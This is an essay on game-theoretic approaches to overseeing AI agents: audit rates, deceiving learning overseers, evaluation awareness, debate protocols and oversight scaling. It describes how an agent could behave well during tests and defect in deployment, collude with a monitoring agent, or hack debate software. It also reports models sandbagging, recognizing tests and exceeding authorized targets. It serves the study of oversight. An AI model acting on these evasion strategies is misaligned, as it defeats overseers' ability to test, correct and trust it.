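In the inspection game, the overseer only needs to know the audit rate above which the agent stops cheating. Suppose she doesn't know the agent's payoffs, so she announces a rate of 100% for the first round and lowers it by five points each round, finding out after each round whether the agent cheated. A short-sighted agent, which cares only about the current round, complies down to 20% and cheats at 15%. She can now audit at 21% and lose 0.21 per round, without ever learning that the agent gains 2 from cheating and loses 8 if she catches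 it. The search takes 18 rounds, and she loses about 19 on average during it, compared with the 18 she would have lost by auditing every time.

She could also halve the range each round. If the agent complies at 50% and 25% but cheats at 12.5%, the threshold lies between the last two rates. After six rounds, she knows it is between 18.8% and 20.3%. *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions* (Poiani and Bernasconi, 2026) uses a similar search to learn an agent's hidden cost of effort from outcomes alone, then commits to a contract that allows for some error.

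Rules with more parts take longer to learn. Researchers measure the loss from learning as Stackelberg regret, which is what the overseer would have earned by using the best fixed rule from the start, with the agent responding to that rule, minus what she did earn. In *Minimax-Optimal Online Contract Design with Unrestricted Bounded Contracts*, Ai, Simchi-Levi and Zhong (2026) prove that for contracts with a separate payment for each of *m* outcomes, the worst-case regret over *T* rounds grows roughly as *T*^(*m*/(*m*+1)). Over a million rounds, that is on the order of 10,000 for two outcomes and 100,000 for five. For linear contracts, Dütting and colleagues report a rate of *T*^(2/3), or about 10,000, however many outcomes there are. Linear contracts, which give the best guarantee against unlisted actions, are therefore also fairly easy to learn.

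An overseer may also have to learn what the agent believes. In simulations for *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch*, the principal started with 300 candidate models of the agent's beliefs and watched its choices over 200 episodes. When each episode had three steps, her estimates settled on the right model. With one step per episode, they sometimes failed to, because the agent rarely reached some situations. When the researchers removed the right model, her estimates never settled on a single model, even though a nearly identical one remained.

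All of these agents respond to each rule as if nothing depended on their answer later.

### An agent that waits for deployment

A far-sighted agent knows that the tests will determine its later audit rate, so it complies in all 20 test rounds as the audit rate falls from 100% to 5%. The overseer concludes that 5% is enough and deploys the agent for 1,000 rounds at that rate. Cheating is then worth 1.5 per round, so the agent gains 1,500 on average and the overseer loses 9,550. By complying during the tests, the agent gave up only 3, because cheating was worthwhile only in the last three rounds. Even if it could have gained 2 by cheating in every test round, it would have given up only 40.

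The plan works only if the overseer keeps the audit rate at 5%. If she notices the first cheat and goes back to auditing every round, the agent gains 1.5, which is less than it gave up. So this kind of deception benefits the agent when the overseer discovers the harm late, or when one job in deployment is worth far more to the agent than any of the tests.

Computer scientists have mostly studied a deceptive agent that picks a false set of payoffs and always acts on them, so the overseer never sees an inconsistency. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one guard and two targets. The defender loses 1 from a successful attack on either target, but the attacker gains 3 from target A and only 1 from target B. If the defender knows these payoffs, she guards A three-quarters of the time and B one-quarter. The attacker then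 attacks A, gaining 0.75 on average, and she loses 0.25. If the attacker instead behaves as though both targets were worth 1 to it, she learns to guard them equally. It then gains 1.5 on average by attacking A, and she loses 0.5.

They prove that in security games like this one, an attacker can always do best by misleading the defender into playing her maximin strategy, the one that maximizes her worst-case payoff. She could have worked out that strategy without observing the attacker, so she has learned nothing useful.

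*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) extends the analysis to all finite games in which one side, the leader, commits first. By faking its responses, the follower can lead her to any outcome that gives her at least the payoff she can guarantee herself, because it can respond to every other commitment in the way that hurts her most. The follower can also compute its best false payoffs efficiently, so it doesn't need enormous computing power to deceive well.

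In the inspection game, this limit happens to protect the overseer. Her security level is −1, and she gets that much from a cheating agent only if she audits every time, which gives the agent −8. An agent that has to keep responding the same way forever therefore can't do better than the 0 it gets by complying. The danger in this game comes from an agent that behaves differently once the test is over.

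The defender with two targets can also protect herself by allowing for the possibility that the attacker is faking its responses. Suppose she commits to guarding B one percentage point less than the rate that seems best. An attacker that claims to value both targets equally must then attack B to be consistent with that claim, which brings it only about 0.5. Gan and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for finding the best policy of this kind, and a rule of thumb for a defender who can't list the attacker's possible payoffs. Outside security games, the problem is harder. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023) describes a proof that even finding an approximately optimal countermeasure is NP-hard in general, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case.

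### Learning slowly on purpose

The overseer could also make deception less attractive by waiting before she uses what she observes. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) models an agent that values a payoff in the next round at only *γ* times the same payoff now. If the overseer waits *D* rounds before acting on an observation, an agent that misleads her gives up payoff now for an advantage that starts *D* rounds later. With payoffs between 0 and 1 in each round, the agent will never sacrifice more than *γ*^*D*/(1 − *γ*) in any round. When the delay is long enough to make this bound small, the agent's responses are almost honest, and the overseer needs a learning method that tolerates small errors.

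The delay she needs depends heavily on the agent's patience:

| Discount factor *γ* | Delay that keeps the sacrifice below 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 51 rounds |
| 0.99 | 757 rounds |
| 0.999 | about 9,900 rounds |

A delay of any length fails to give this protection against an agent that values all rounds equally. Wu and colleagues also rely on the agent discounting future rewards. Although their principal sees only the agent's reports and her own rewards, her regret over *T* rounds grows no faster than about √*T*, or about 1,000 over a million rounds.

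Haghtalab and colleagues suggest that discounting can represent an agent's doubt about whether it will still be participating in later rounds. AI companies replace their models often, which might make the models short-sighted. But a model that cares about what its successors do would plan well beyond its own deployment. Even a short deployment can also contain millions of rounds.

### An overseer who never stops learning

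The overseer could keep adjusting, favoring whatever has worked best so far, instead of testing first and then fixing a rule. No-regret algorithms do this and guarantee that her average regret per round shrinks toward zero as the game goes on. Unlike Stackelberg regret, this regret is what she would have earned by playing the best single action in every round against the moves the agent actually made, minus what she did earn.

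In the inspection game, an overseer who always audits loses 1 per round. A no-regret overseer who learns after each round whether the agent cheated will therefore lose at most slightly more than 1 per round on average, however far ahead the agent reasons. With a standard algorithm and 1,000 rounds, the excess is at most about 0.19 per round.

But this measure holds the agent's moves fixed, so it doesn't account for how the agent would have responded to a different rule. The overseer can have no regret and still lose much more than the 0.21 she would have lost by committing to a 21% audit rate. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that a player who plans ahead can earn about as much against a no-regret learner as it would by committing to a strategy in advance, so the agent takes over the advantage of moving first. In the inspection game, the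 agent would cheat slightly less than 10% of the time. The overseer would learn that audits aren't worth their cost, and in each round the agent would gain almost 0.2 while she would lose almost 1.

If she has more than two options, the agent may be able to do even better. This game is adapted from one in the same paper:

| | Overseer plays left | Overseer plays middle | Overseer plays right |
|---|---|---|---|
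| Agent plays top | overseer +0.1, agent 0 | overseer −1, agent −2 | overseer 0, agent −2 |
| Agent plays bottom | overseer −1, agent 0 | overseer +1, agent −2 | overseer 0, agent +2 |

By committing to a fixed strategy, the agent could get at most 0. Suppose instead that it plays top for 500 rounds and then bottom for 500, while the overseer always picks the option that would have earned the most so far, as many standard no-regret algorithms approximately do:

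1. In rounds 1 to 500, she plays left and earns 50.
2. In rounds 501 to 550, she keeps playing left and loses the 50 again.
3. From round 551, she plays right and earns nothing, while the agent gains 2 per round. Middle would now earn her 1 per round, but it did so badly in the first half that its total catches up only at the very end.

The agent gains 900. The overseer finishes with 0, and no single option would have earned her more, so she has no regret.

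Swap regret, a stricter measure, would have exposed the mistake. It compares her earnings with what she could have earned by replacing each option with another one every time she used it. She could have earned 450 more by playing middle every time she played right. Deng and colleagues prove that if the learner has no swap regret, the other player can't gain more in the long run than it would by committing first. When the learner has only two options, ordinary no-regret learning gives the same guarantee, so it protects an overseer who chooses only between auditing and not auditing from the worse kind of exploitation.

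An agent may find it difficult to exploit a learner fully, because computing the best strategy can be intractable (*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, 2026). But the agent can still benefit from a strategy that isn't the best, such as the very simple one above.

### What passing a test tells the overseer

AI companies test a model before releasing it for much the same reason that the overseer ran her 20 rounds. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) argues that such tests will stop being informative unless their designers allow for models that reason about the tests. A system can also defeat a test without planning to. The paper cites an experiment with digital organisms in which researchers tried to prevent fast replication by checking for it during certain episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate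 slowly in those episodes and fast in the others.

In the paper's main example, a company gives a coding assistant 1,000 test jobs and, if it never writes insecure code in them, releases it to do 10,000 real jobs. The company initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned and wants to sabotage real jobs. Kovařík and colleagues work out the first, second and last cases below. The other two apply their model to particular numbers.

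| Misaligned assistant | Chance that it passes | Jobs it sabotages if released |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotages 1% of all jobs, without strategy | 0.004% | 100 |
| Can't tell tests from real jobs | 37% | 10 |
| Recognizes 90% of tests | 37% | 100 |
| Recognizes 1% of real jobs | 100% | 100 |
| Always knows which is which | 100% | 10,000 |

If the company assumes the first case, a perfect score reduces the chance of misalignment from 50% to less than 1 in 20,000. In the second case, the assistant chooses how often to sabotage. Sabotaging more often causes more harm after release but makes release less likely, and the assistant's best rate is about 1 in 1,000. A perfect score then leaves a 27% chance of misalignment. More tests wouldn't make the company more likely to catch the assistant, because it would respond by sabotaging less often, but they would limit the harm. After 10,000 tests, it would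 sabotage only about one real job.

More tests don't help in the fourth case, because the assistant complies whenever it is unsure whether a job is a test and waits for one that could only be real. In this model, waiting is its best plan if it can recognize at least about 1 in 1,000 real jobs.

All these figures assume that the company notices every act of sabotage in the tests. An assistant that knows a method the company can't recognize would use that one, so testing doesn't solve the problem of unlisted actions.

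Developers may not be able to keep their tests realistic enough. More capable AI will help them write convincing tests but will also be better at spotting tests, and Kovařík and colleagues consider it an open question which effect will be larger. An overseer can avoid part of the problem by testing the agent on real work. When she audits a random 21% of deployed rounds, nothing distinguishes those rounds from the rest until the agent has acted, but any cheating she misses does real harm.

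### Recognizing a test and acting on it

A model can strategically defeat a test only if it recognizes the test and has a reason to behave differently because of it. The evidence that models recognize tests is much stronger than the evidence that they change their behavior as a result.

Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often detected that it was being tested, and that its responses included a stated preference for the researchers to be honest about it. Apollo Research, a safety organization that tests models for deception, found signs of this awareness in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra when it reasoned at length, according to Forkast. There were still more signs in its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the system card, the capabilities and safety report that OpenAI published with the model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz,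 who quotes the card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), expects later versions to detect tests every time unless OpenAI changes course.

Tests can still limit the damage when the agent recognizes some of them. In the coding example, an assistant that recognized 41% of its tests and never mistook a real job for a test would sabotage about 17 jobs instead of 10. But the models' written reasoning may not show the true rate, because a model may recognize a test without writing it down or write down a suspicion that it doesn't act on.

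In a few examples, models considered acting on what they had recognized. Kovařík and colleagues reproduce the reasoning of Claude 3.7, which had read that a high score in biology would prevent its deployment. It planned to give some wrong answers, then decided that the real test was probably whether it would do so, and answered correctly. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 sometimes did badly on purpose to avoid losing capabilities that it needed for a long-term goal. The goals that the testers put in its instructions strongly influenced its deceptive behavior, so the result is better evidence of what the model can do than of what it would do unprompted.

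A model can also recognize a test but misunderstand it. Researchers at OpenAI describe how a model may identify a test of whether it refuses dangerous instructions, yet conclude that it will be rewarded for following them, so its awareness lowers its score. In other cases, what a model recognizes may hardly affect its behavior, as in Anthropic's replays of the Mythos 5 incident.

Good results are therefore hard to interpret. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Astra may have better judgment, or it may have recognized the test because it resembled a famous incident. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other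 settings, and that readers should consider that absence alongside the findings on test awareness.

Mowshowitz suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra held back on some biology tests because it detected that it was being tested. He bases this on uneven scores, but one outside evaluator found large improvements in the same area, so the scores alone don't show whether the model held back.

Developers could measure how signs of a test affect a model's behavior by giving it the same task with and without them. An overall score can hide the difference. Suppose a model recognizes 40% of its tests and behaves well in all of those, but behaves well in only 95% of the rest. It would score 97% overall, but would misbehave in 5% of real jobs that look like the tests it didn't recognize. Comparing the tests a model recognizes with different tests it doesn't recognize would be less reliable, because the tests may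 differ in other ways.

### Models that think about their own training

During training, developers change a model based on what they observe it do, so a model trying to preserve its current goals has a reason to mislead them. It would be in the same position as the far-sighted agent in the test rounds, except that the developers would respond by changing the model itself and not only the rules it faces.

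*Training Agents on the Aftermath of Their Actions* reports some evidence that models already adjust their actions at times based on how they expect those actions to affect later versions of the model. In some cases, they describe those versions as their own future selves.

A model can reason about how its answers will affect its training without having a bad goal, and it can be hard to tell whether this reasoning changes what it answers. Suppose a model believes that one answer is right but that its developers expect another. It might reason that training would penalize the honest answer and so make it less honest, and then give the expected answer. Developers who read this reasoning still couldn't be sure that it caused the answer, since a model may give the expected answer just because training rewards it.

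*Training Agents on the Aftermath of Their Actions* also distinguishes between a model's ability to explain a consequence and the weight it gives that consequence when it acts. The 2026 hacking incidents suggest that a model can explain a consequence and still give it little weight. If models come to give weight to how training will change their successors, delay will protect an overseer much less, because the agent will no longer discount what happens after its last round.

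## Can a weaker judge rely on strong agents to check each other?

An overseer learns little from testing an agent that can tell a test from real work. But some tests work even when the agent knows everything about them except the result of a coin toss. Computer scientists have studied such tests, called interactive proofs, since the 1980s. A powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a much weaker verifier that a statement is true. The verifier's task is to accept true statements and reject false ones, whatever the prover does.

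### A test that no prover can cheat

The standard example uses graphs, which are sets of points with lines connecting some of them. Two graphs are the same (isomorphic) if relabeling the points of one turns it into the other. A ring of six points and a pair of separate triangles both have six points and six lines, with two lines at every point, but no relabeling turns one into the other. In large graphs, such differences can be very hard to find, and nobody knows a way to write a short proof of the difference for every pair of graphs that differ.

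In 1991, Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, described how a prover can demonstrate the difference anyway:

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the two graphs.
2. She shuffles its labels at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover says which graph she picked.
4. If the answer is wrong, she rejects the claim that the graphs differ.

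If the graphs differ, a sufficiently powerful prover always answers correctly. If they are the same, no prover can tell from the shuffled copy which graph the verifier picked, so any prover is right only half the time. A cheating prover's chance of passing 20 rounds is 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million.

This calculation covers every answer the prover could give, including answers based on reasoning the verifier could never follow, so she doesn't have to predict the prover or know its goals. Kalai (2025) explains in *Lecture 17* that these proofs get their power from the verifier's randomness. Without it, they could establish only statements that already have short proofs she could check by herself.

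Interactive proofs can settle a wide range of mathematical questions, but an overseer often has a less precise question, such as whether a contract is well drafted. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out that the main theorems about interactive proofs no longer hold in general when the answer depends on human judgments that nobody can reduce to a formula. They argue that a weak verifier can still succeed if two provers compete.

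### Two agents and a judge

The idea of using competing AI agents this way comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). Two agents play a zero-sum game in which each answers a question and they then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which agent said the most true and useful things.

Suppose two agents are debating where the judge should go on vacation. One says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge can be wrong at any earlier point in the debate, as long as she is right at the end, when neither agent can change her mind with another statement.

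A debate can be short because it follows a single line of argument. Suppose an agent claims that there are 78,500 prime numbers below a million, when there are really 78,498. The agent must also say how many there are in each half of the range. The two figures have to add up to 78,500, so at least one is wrong, and the opponent points to it. After about 20 halvings, the two agents are arguing about whether one number is prime. The judge has done some additions and checked one number instead of a million.

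Irving and colleagues prove that a judge limited to fast calculations can settle any question in a class called PSPACE if both agents play perfectly. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, such as finding perfect play in a game of Go with a limit on the number of turns.

Real agents and judges are imperfect, so the proposal also depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues hope that, if so, both agents will try to tell the truth in every equilibrium, because a liar would lose to an honest opponent. The overseer then doesn't have to find the flaws in an agent's argument or reason as far ahead as the agent does, because the opposing agent has a reason to do this for her.

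For debate to work, the debaters have to be about equally capable, or the stronger one could tell lies that the other can't refute. They must also really oppose each other, and training must bring them close to the equilibrium. The judge has to recognize the better argument at the end of the debate, even if it contradicts something she already believes. Irving and colleagues worry about this last condition because people tend to judge an argument by whether they like its conclusion.

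"AI Safety via Debate" reports an experiment with a small neural network as the judge. When the judge saw six random pixels of a handwritten digit, it identified the digit 59.4% of the time. Two programs then took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge sided with the honest program on 88.9% of the images, even though an image counted as a loss if any of the nine possible lies succeeded. In these debates, the liar had to name its digit in advance. When it could switch digits during the debate, the honest program won 74.4% of the time.

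### Flaws that neither side can find

Some lies are easy to tell but very hard to refute, a problem that Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described in 2020 as obfuscated arguments. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) say in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that the problem arose naturally in earlier debate experiments, and explain it with an example about prime numbers.

A quick test can show that the product of two large primes isn't prime, but there is no known fast way for an ordinary computer to find its factors. A dishonest debater might claim that such a product is prime. It could divide the numbers up to the product's square root into ten ranges and say that none of them contains a factor.

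The honest debater knows that one of these ten statements is false but can't tell which. It has to challenge one, and the dishonest debater then divides that range into ten smaller ones. If the honest debater picks a range without a factor, it loses. If it guesses each time, the chance that its chosen range still contains a factor after three rounds is only 1 in 1,000.

The dishonest debater doesn't know where the factor is either, so it can win without being more capable than its opponent. Matching the debaters' abilities therefore doesn't solve the problem.

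### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) avoid the problem by requiring a debater to write out its whole argument, step by step. Its opponent points to one step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. A liar therefore can't hide a false step in a part of the argument that nobody has worked out. They call this doubly-efficient debate because both the honest debater and the judge can work efficiently. The honest debater wins even if the liar has unlimited computing power.

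When a step depends on human judgment, the agent has to state how likely people are to agree with it. Suppose an agent reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn leaves one out because of flawed methods. It might state a 75% chance that a person would agree the methods are flawed. If its opponent objects, the overseer asks human raters, and the agent wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

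The number of ratings doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but it can still be very large. Suppose a small shift in people's judgments never changes the chance of reaching a given conclusion by more than the same amount. With the constants in the published protocol, settling one disputed step would then take about 20 million ratings. A practical version could presumably use far fewer.

The method works only for arguments that people could check in full if they had enough time. An agent that writes software would have to explain why every part of its code works, which would lose much of the original debates' efficiency. The debaters must also predict human judgments very accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if the raters are consistently wrong about some questions.

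### Putting probabilities on the parts

The 2025 protocol keeps the debates short but changes what each side has to do. One agent, the prover, breaks a claim into parts. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each part is true. The prover must then pick a part and label that estimate as too high or too low.

Suppose the prover has broken a false claim into ten parts, exactly one of which is false, and neither agent knows which. The estimator says that one part is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks a part at random and says the figure is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, averaging zero. In the original debate, the honest agent lost if nobody could find the flaw. In this version, the prover has to find an error in the estimator's figures, so a flaw that nobody can find no longer helps the dishonest agent.

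Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can do this against any dishonest prover without enormously more computing power, as long as each claim has only a few parts. Their bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of *q* × 2^(3*q*) for a claim with *q* parts. This factor is 128 for two parts but about 11 billion for ten, so even the small example above would be impractical if the estimator really needed that much computation.

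An honest prover can win only if its argument is stable, meaning that small errors about the parts don't change the conclusion much. The paper measures this with a number *ρ* (rho). If each part has at most an *ε* chance of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a *ρ* × *ε* chance of being wrong.

For example, suppose the claim is that most studies find that a drug works, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so *ρ* is 4. An argument that needs all of its 100 steps to be correct is much less stable, with a *ρ* of 100. If each step has a 1% chance of being wrong and no two steps are ever wrong together, the argument is certain to fail.

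The protocol rejects some correct arguments because it can't distinguish them from false ones. This makes it less useful but not less safe, since an honest estimator can still defeat a false argument that is unstable. The July 2026 revision of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem that came from an incorrect definition of stability.

### Experiments with weaker judges

In the best-known early experiments, from 2023 and 2024, the judge answered questions about a text that only the debaters could see. Researchers compared debate with consultancy, where a single agent argues for an answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that both human and AI judges were more accurate with debate.

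The comparison was somewhat unfair to consultancy, because the researchers made the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time. Debate also helped less when the judge could read the text. Much of its benefit may therefore have come from debaters quoting useful passages, which would not help an overseer who can see all of the agent's work but can't understand it.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes an experiment that avoids both problems. A stronger model solves a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argues for its solution. In the debate condition, a critic also says whether it agrees, and neither has to defend an answer it considers wrong. A weaker model sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, and judges whether the solution is correct.

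The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score (macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions).

| Stronger model | Judge | Problems each solves alone | Change in judge's score, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% and 65% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% and 52% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% and 59% | +1.4 (not significant) |
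| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% and 13% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% and 29% | +15.7 |

The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and the judge checked what it said. In the two pairs without a clear gain, the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's objections instead of checking them. The size of the gap in ability doesn't explain these differences. Where debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from accepting wrong solutions. One independent critique gave nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

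Elasky and colleagues present this explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairs. None of the models was trying to deceive the judge, so the experiment shows when an honest critic is useful but doesn't test whether a judge can withstand clever deception, which is the most important danger here.

Very weak judges may do better if the agents cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI models work through their disagreement together, and the judge evaluates the result. Compared with debate, this raised accuracy by an average of 6.3% for the weakest judge and lowered it by 3.7% and 2.8% for stronger ones. Checking an agreement is apparently easier for a weak judge than settling an argument between two clever opponents. But the judge then relies on the agents not to agree on something false, which is the risk that debate is meant to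 reduce.

People may be better judges of debates than weak AI models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested both on expert-level questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries. Debate helped the people, but the results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, though the drop could be due to chance. Developers can't afford to have people judge every debate during training, so they would use AI judges for most of them. They would have to check each AI judge separately, because one that does well without debate may do worse with it.

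### What happens as the gap grows?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the success of oversight depends on the gap in general ability between the overseer and the model it oversees. They had many AI models play four games in which one side tries to defeat the other's oversight. They rated general ability with Elo scores, the system used in chess, based on which model's answers people prefer. A gap of 400 points means people would prefer the stronger model's answer about 91% of the time.

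The results give estimates of how often oversight would succeed at that gap. With these estimates, oversight can proceed in stages, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next.

| Game | What the stronger side tries to do | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | persuade the judge of a wrong answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | stay hidden among five other players who vote on whom to eliminate | 13.5% |
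| Backdoor Code | hide a harmful function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | escape from a fictional AI company | 9.4% |

By this estimate, a judge at this gap hardly benefits from listening to the debate, since tossing a coin would give the right answer 50% of the time. Debate looks much better than the other three games, but a player who acts at random almost never wins those.

The games also differ in which side gains more from being more capable. In Debate and Wargames, greater capability helped the overseer but barely helped its opponent. In Backdoor Code, it helped the attacker more than the overseer. When attackers were more capable, more of their backdoors worked, though the backdoors were no better hidden.

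The success rates fall further as the gap widens. These rates are rough estimates from simple games with models available in early 2025, and the models deceived their overseers only because they were instructed to. Engels and colleagues also assume that the two debaters really argue against each other.

### Agents that cooperate with each other

This assumption matters in the inspection game. Suppose a second agent reads all of the first agent's work, and the overseer audits only what it flags. The first agent still gains 2 from undetected cheating and loses 8 if an audit catches it, so it complies as long as the second agent flags more than 20% of cheats. If the second agent also wrongly flags 5% of honest work, the overseer loses an average of 0.05 per round, compared with 0.21 if she audited 21% of the work at random.

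But the second agent needs a reason to report what it finds. Suppose it spots every cheat, the overseer pays it for each one that an audit confirms, and the two agents can pay each other. If the overseer pays less than 2, the first agent can pay the second to stay silent and still profit from cheating. If she pays more than 8, the agents can stage a cheat, accept the penalty and share the reward. Only a payment between 2 and 8 prevents both schemes. No payment works if the agents share a goal that matters more to them than the money.

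AI agents sometimes help each other at their own expense, as the agents who volunteered in the Hugging Face case did. Those agents weren't competing in a debate, so the case doesn't show that debaters would do the same.

The debaters need to be equally capable. The easiest way to achieve this is to use two copies of the same model, but copies are also likely to have the same aims and blind spots. An overseer could use a different model as the critic, but a much weaker one may miss flaws.

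Irving and colleagues suggest giving each debater access to the other's internal computations, which would make deliberate lies easy to discover. They also warn against rewarding both debaters when they seem honest, because the two could then tell consistent lies. In the 2023 protocol, the judge questions separate copies of each debater that can't communicate, which makes it harder for a liar to keep its story consistent. These measures all depend on the overseer controlling how the agents communicate, and OpenAI failed to control this in the Hugging Face case.

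### Actions outside the debate

An interactive proof protects the verifier against every possible message, but only if the prover can do nothing except send messages. A prover that could read the verifier's computer would know the result of each coin toss and pass every round of the graph test. Like an audit rate, the proof's guarantee doesn't cover actions left out of its description of the game.

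Irving and colleagues consider two attacks of this kind. A debater might hack the software that runs the debate so that both sides win forever, or it might manipulate the judge into doing something dangerous. They suggest keeping statements short, so that manipulating the judge would take many statements, giving the opponent time to expose it. But they acknowledge that an agent's first successful attack might free it from oversight altogether.

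Debate also evaluates only what an agent proposes. For an agent that acts in the world, such as one operating a robot, Irving and colleagues would hold a separate debate about each action. The overseer would still need something like a sandbox to stop the agent from taking actions it hasn't proposed.

### Does training reach the equilibrium?

Even if honesty is the best strategy in equilibrium, training may not reach that equilibrium. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle. Both agents learn to be honest, then lose the ability to expose lies because they no longer encounter any. One of them starts lying again and wins for a while. Training against older versions of the opponent sometimes prevents such cycles, but is not guaranteed to.

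Coming close to the equilibrium may not be enough either. An agent that expects to lose an honest debate has a reason to try a misleading argument, since it is no worse off if the argument fails.

The theorem about prover-estimator debate allows for imperfect training, but the margin is very small. In a debate of depth 3 (a claim that the prover can break down three times) with a *ρ* of 4, guaranteeing correct answers at least 95% of the time requires training to bring each agent within about 0.00004 of its best possible payoff, on a scale from −1 to 1. The assumptions about the arguments also have to hold for all but about 0.004% of questions. Each additional level of depth divides both margins by 4. These requirements may be stricter than necessary, and debates might work in practice without meeting them.

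The overseer can at least check whether training has worked without judging the answers herself. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that if the agents can't break their claims into stable parts that they know how to answer, the prover's average payoff stays below a known threshold. She can therefore treat a payoff below that threshold as a warning.

This check covers only how the agents behave during training. Irving and colleagues would stop holding debates after training and use the agent's answers directly, so an agent that recognized the change could start to lie. In the 2023 protocol, the opponent keeps checking answers during real use, and the overseer trusts an answer unless the opponent objects. No human judges these debates, so the overseer is protected only if the opponent still looks for errors and reports them.

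## Does equilibrium analysis still guide the design of oversight?

The theorems about debate describe what happens when both debaters play close to an equilibrium. The 21% audit rate in the inspection game also comes from working out the agent's best response. An overseer who reasons less well than her agent has to decide how far to trust such results, and that depends on what she uses them for. She might want to predict what the agent will do, reject rules that would fail even if everyone understood the game, or find rules that still work when some players misunderstand it.

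### What the players have to know

In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) work out what players must know for their expectations to form an equilibrium. With two players, it is enough that each knows both players' payoffs, knows that the other is rational, and knows what the other expects. A rational player chooses whatever gives it the highest average payoff given its beliefs, and a player who knows something assigns it a probability of 1.

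The inspection game shows why this is enough. Suppose the agent is unsure whether the overseer will audit, but knows that she is rational, what her payoffs are and how often she expects it to cheat. Auditing and not auditing must then be equally good for her given that expectation, which is only possible if she expects it to cheat 10% of the time. By the same reasoning, it must expect her to audit 20% of the time. These are the equilibrium rates, even if neither side actually randomizes.

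Equilibrium between two players does not require common knowledge, the endless chain in which each side knows that the other knows. Many economists, including Aumann and Brandenburger in their earlier work, had thought it did. With three or more players, the players' expectations do have to be common knowledge, and their beliefs may differ only because they have different information. Someone who oversees two agents, or judges a debate between them, therefore needs stricter conditions than someone who oversees one.

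Players can also end up in equilibrium by accident, without meeting the conditions. But Aumann and Brandenburger show with examples that the guarantee disappears if any of the conditions is missing, and each of the overseer's handicaps removes at least one:

- If she can't compute her best response, she isn't rational in this sense, even if she knows every payoff.
- If she reasons fewer steps than the agent, she is wrong about what it expects. A level-2 overseer thinks that the agent expects random audits, for example, when a level-3 agent expects none.
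- If she has never thought of one of the agent's actions, she doesn't know the payoffs. Aumann and Brandenburger give all players the same list of actions, so their framework can't even describe her situation.

They call knowledge of what others will do "undoubtedly a strong assumption". To show that one person can know what another expects, they describe a car buyer who has seen the dealer's statistics on how customers bargain. An AI agent may have learned similar statistics about people from its training data, but its overseer would have to know what it concludes from them. In the Hugging Face case, an overseer who worked out the best response to the actual scoring would have predicted the wrong behavior, because the agents were responding to a scorer that didn't exist.

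Commitment removes only one of these conditions. The overseer no longer has to know what the agent expects, because the agent can see the audit rate.

### Predictions the overseer can't make

Economists can solve games that contain an unaware player. With Halpern and Rêgo's model, for example, they can predict how much an overseer loses when she doesn't know about a cheating method that audits often miss. But only someone who knows about the method can make this prediction. If that person told her about it, she would change her audit rate and the prediction would be false.

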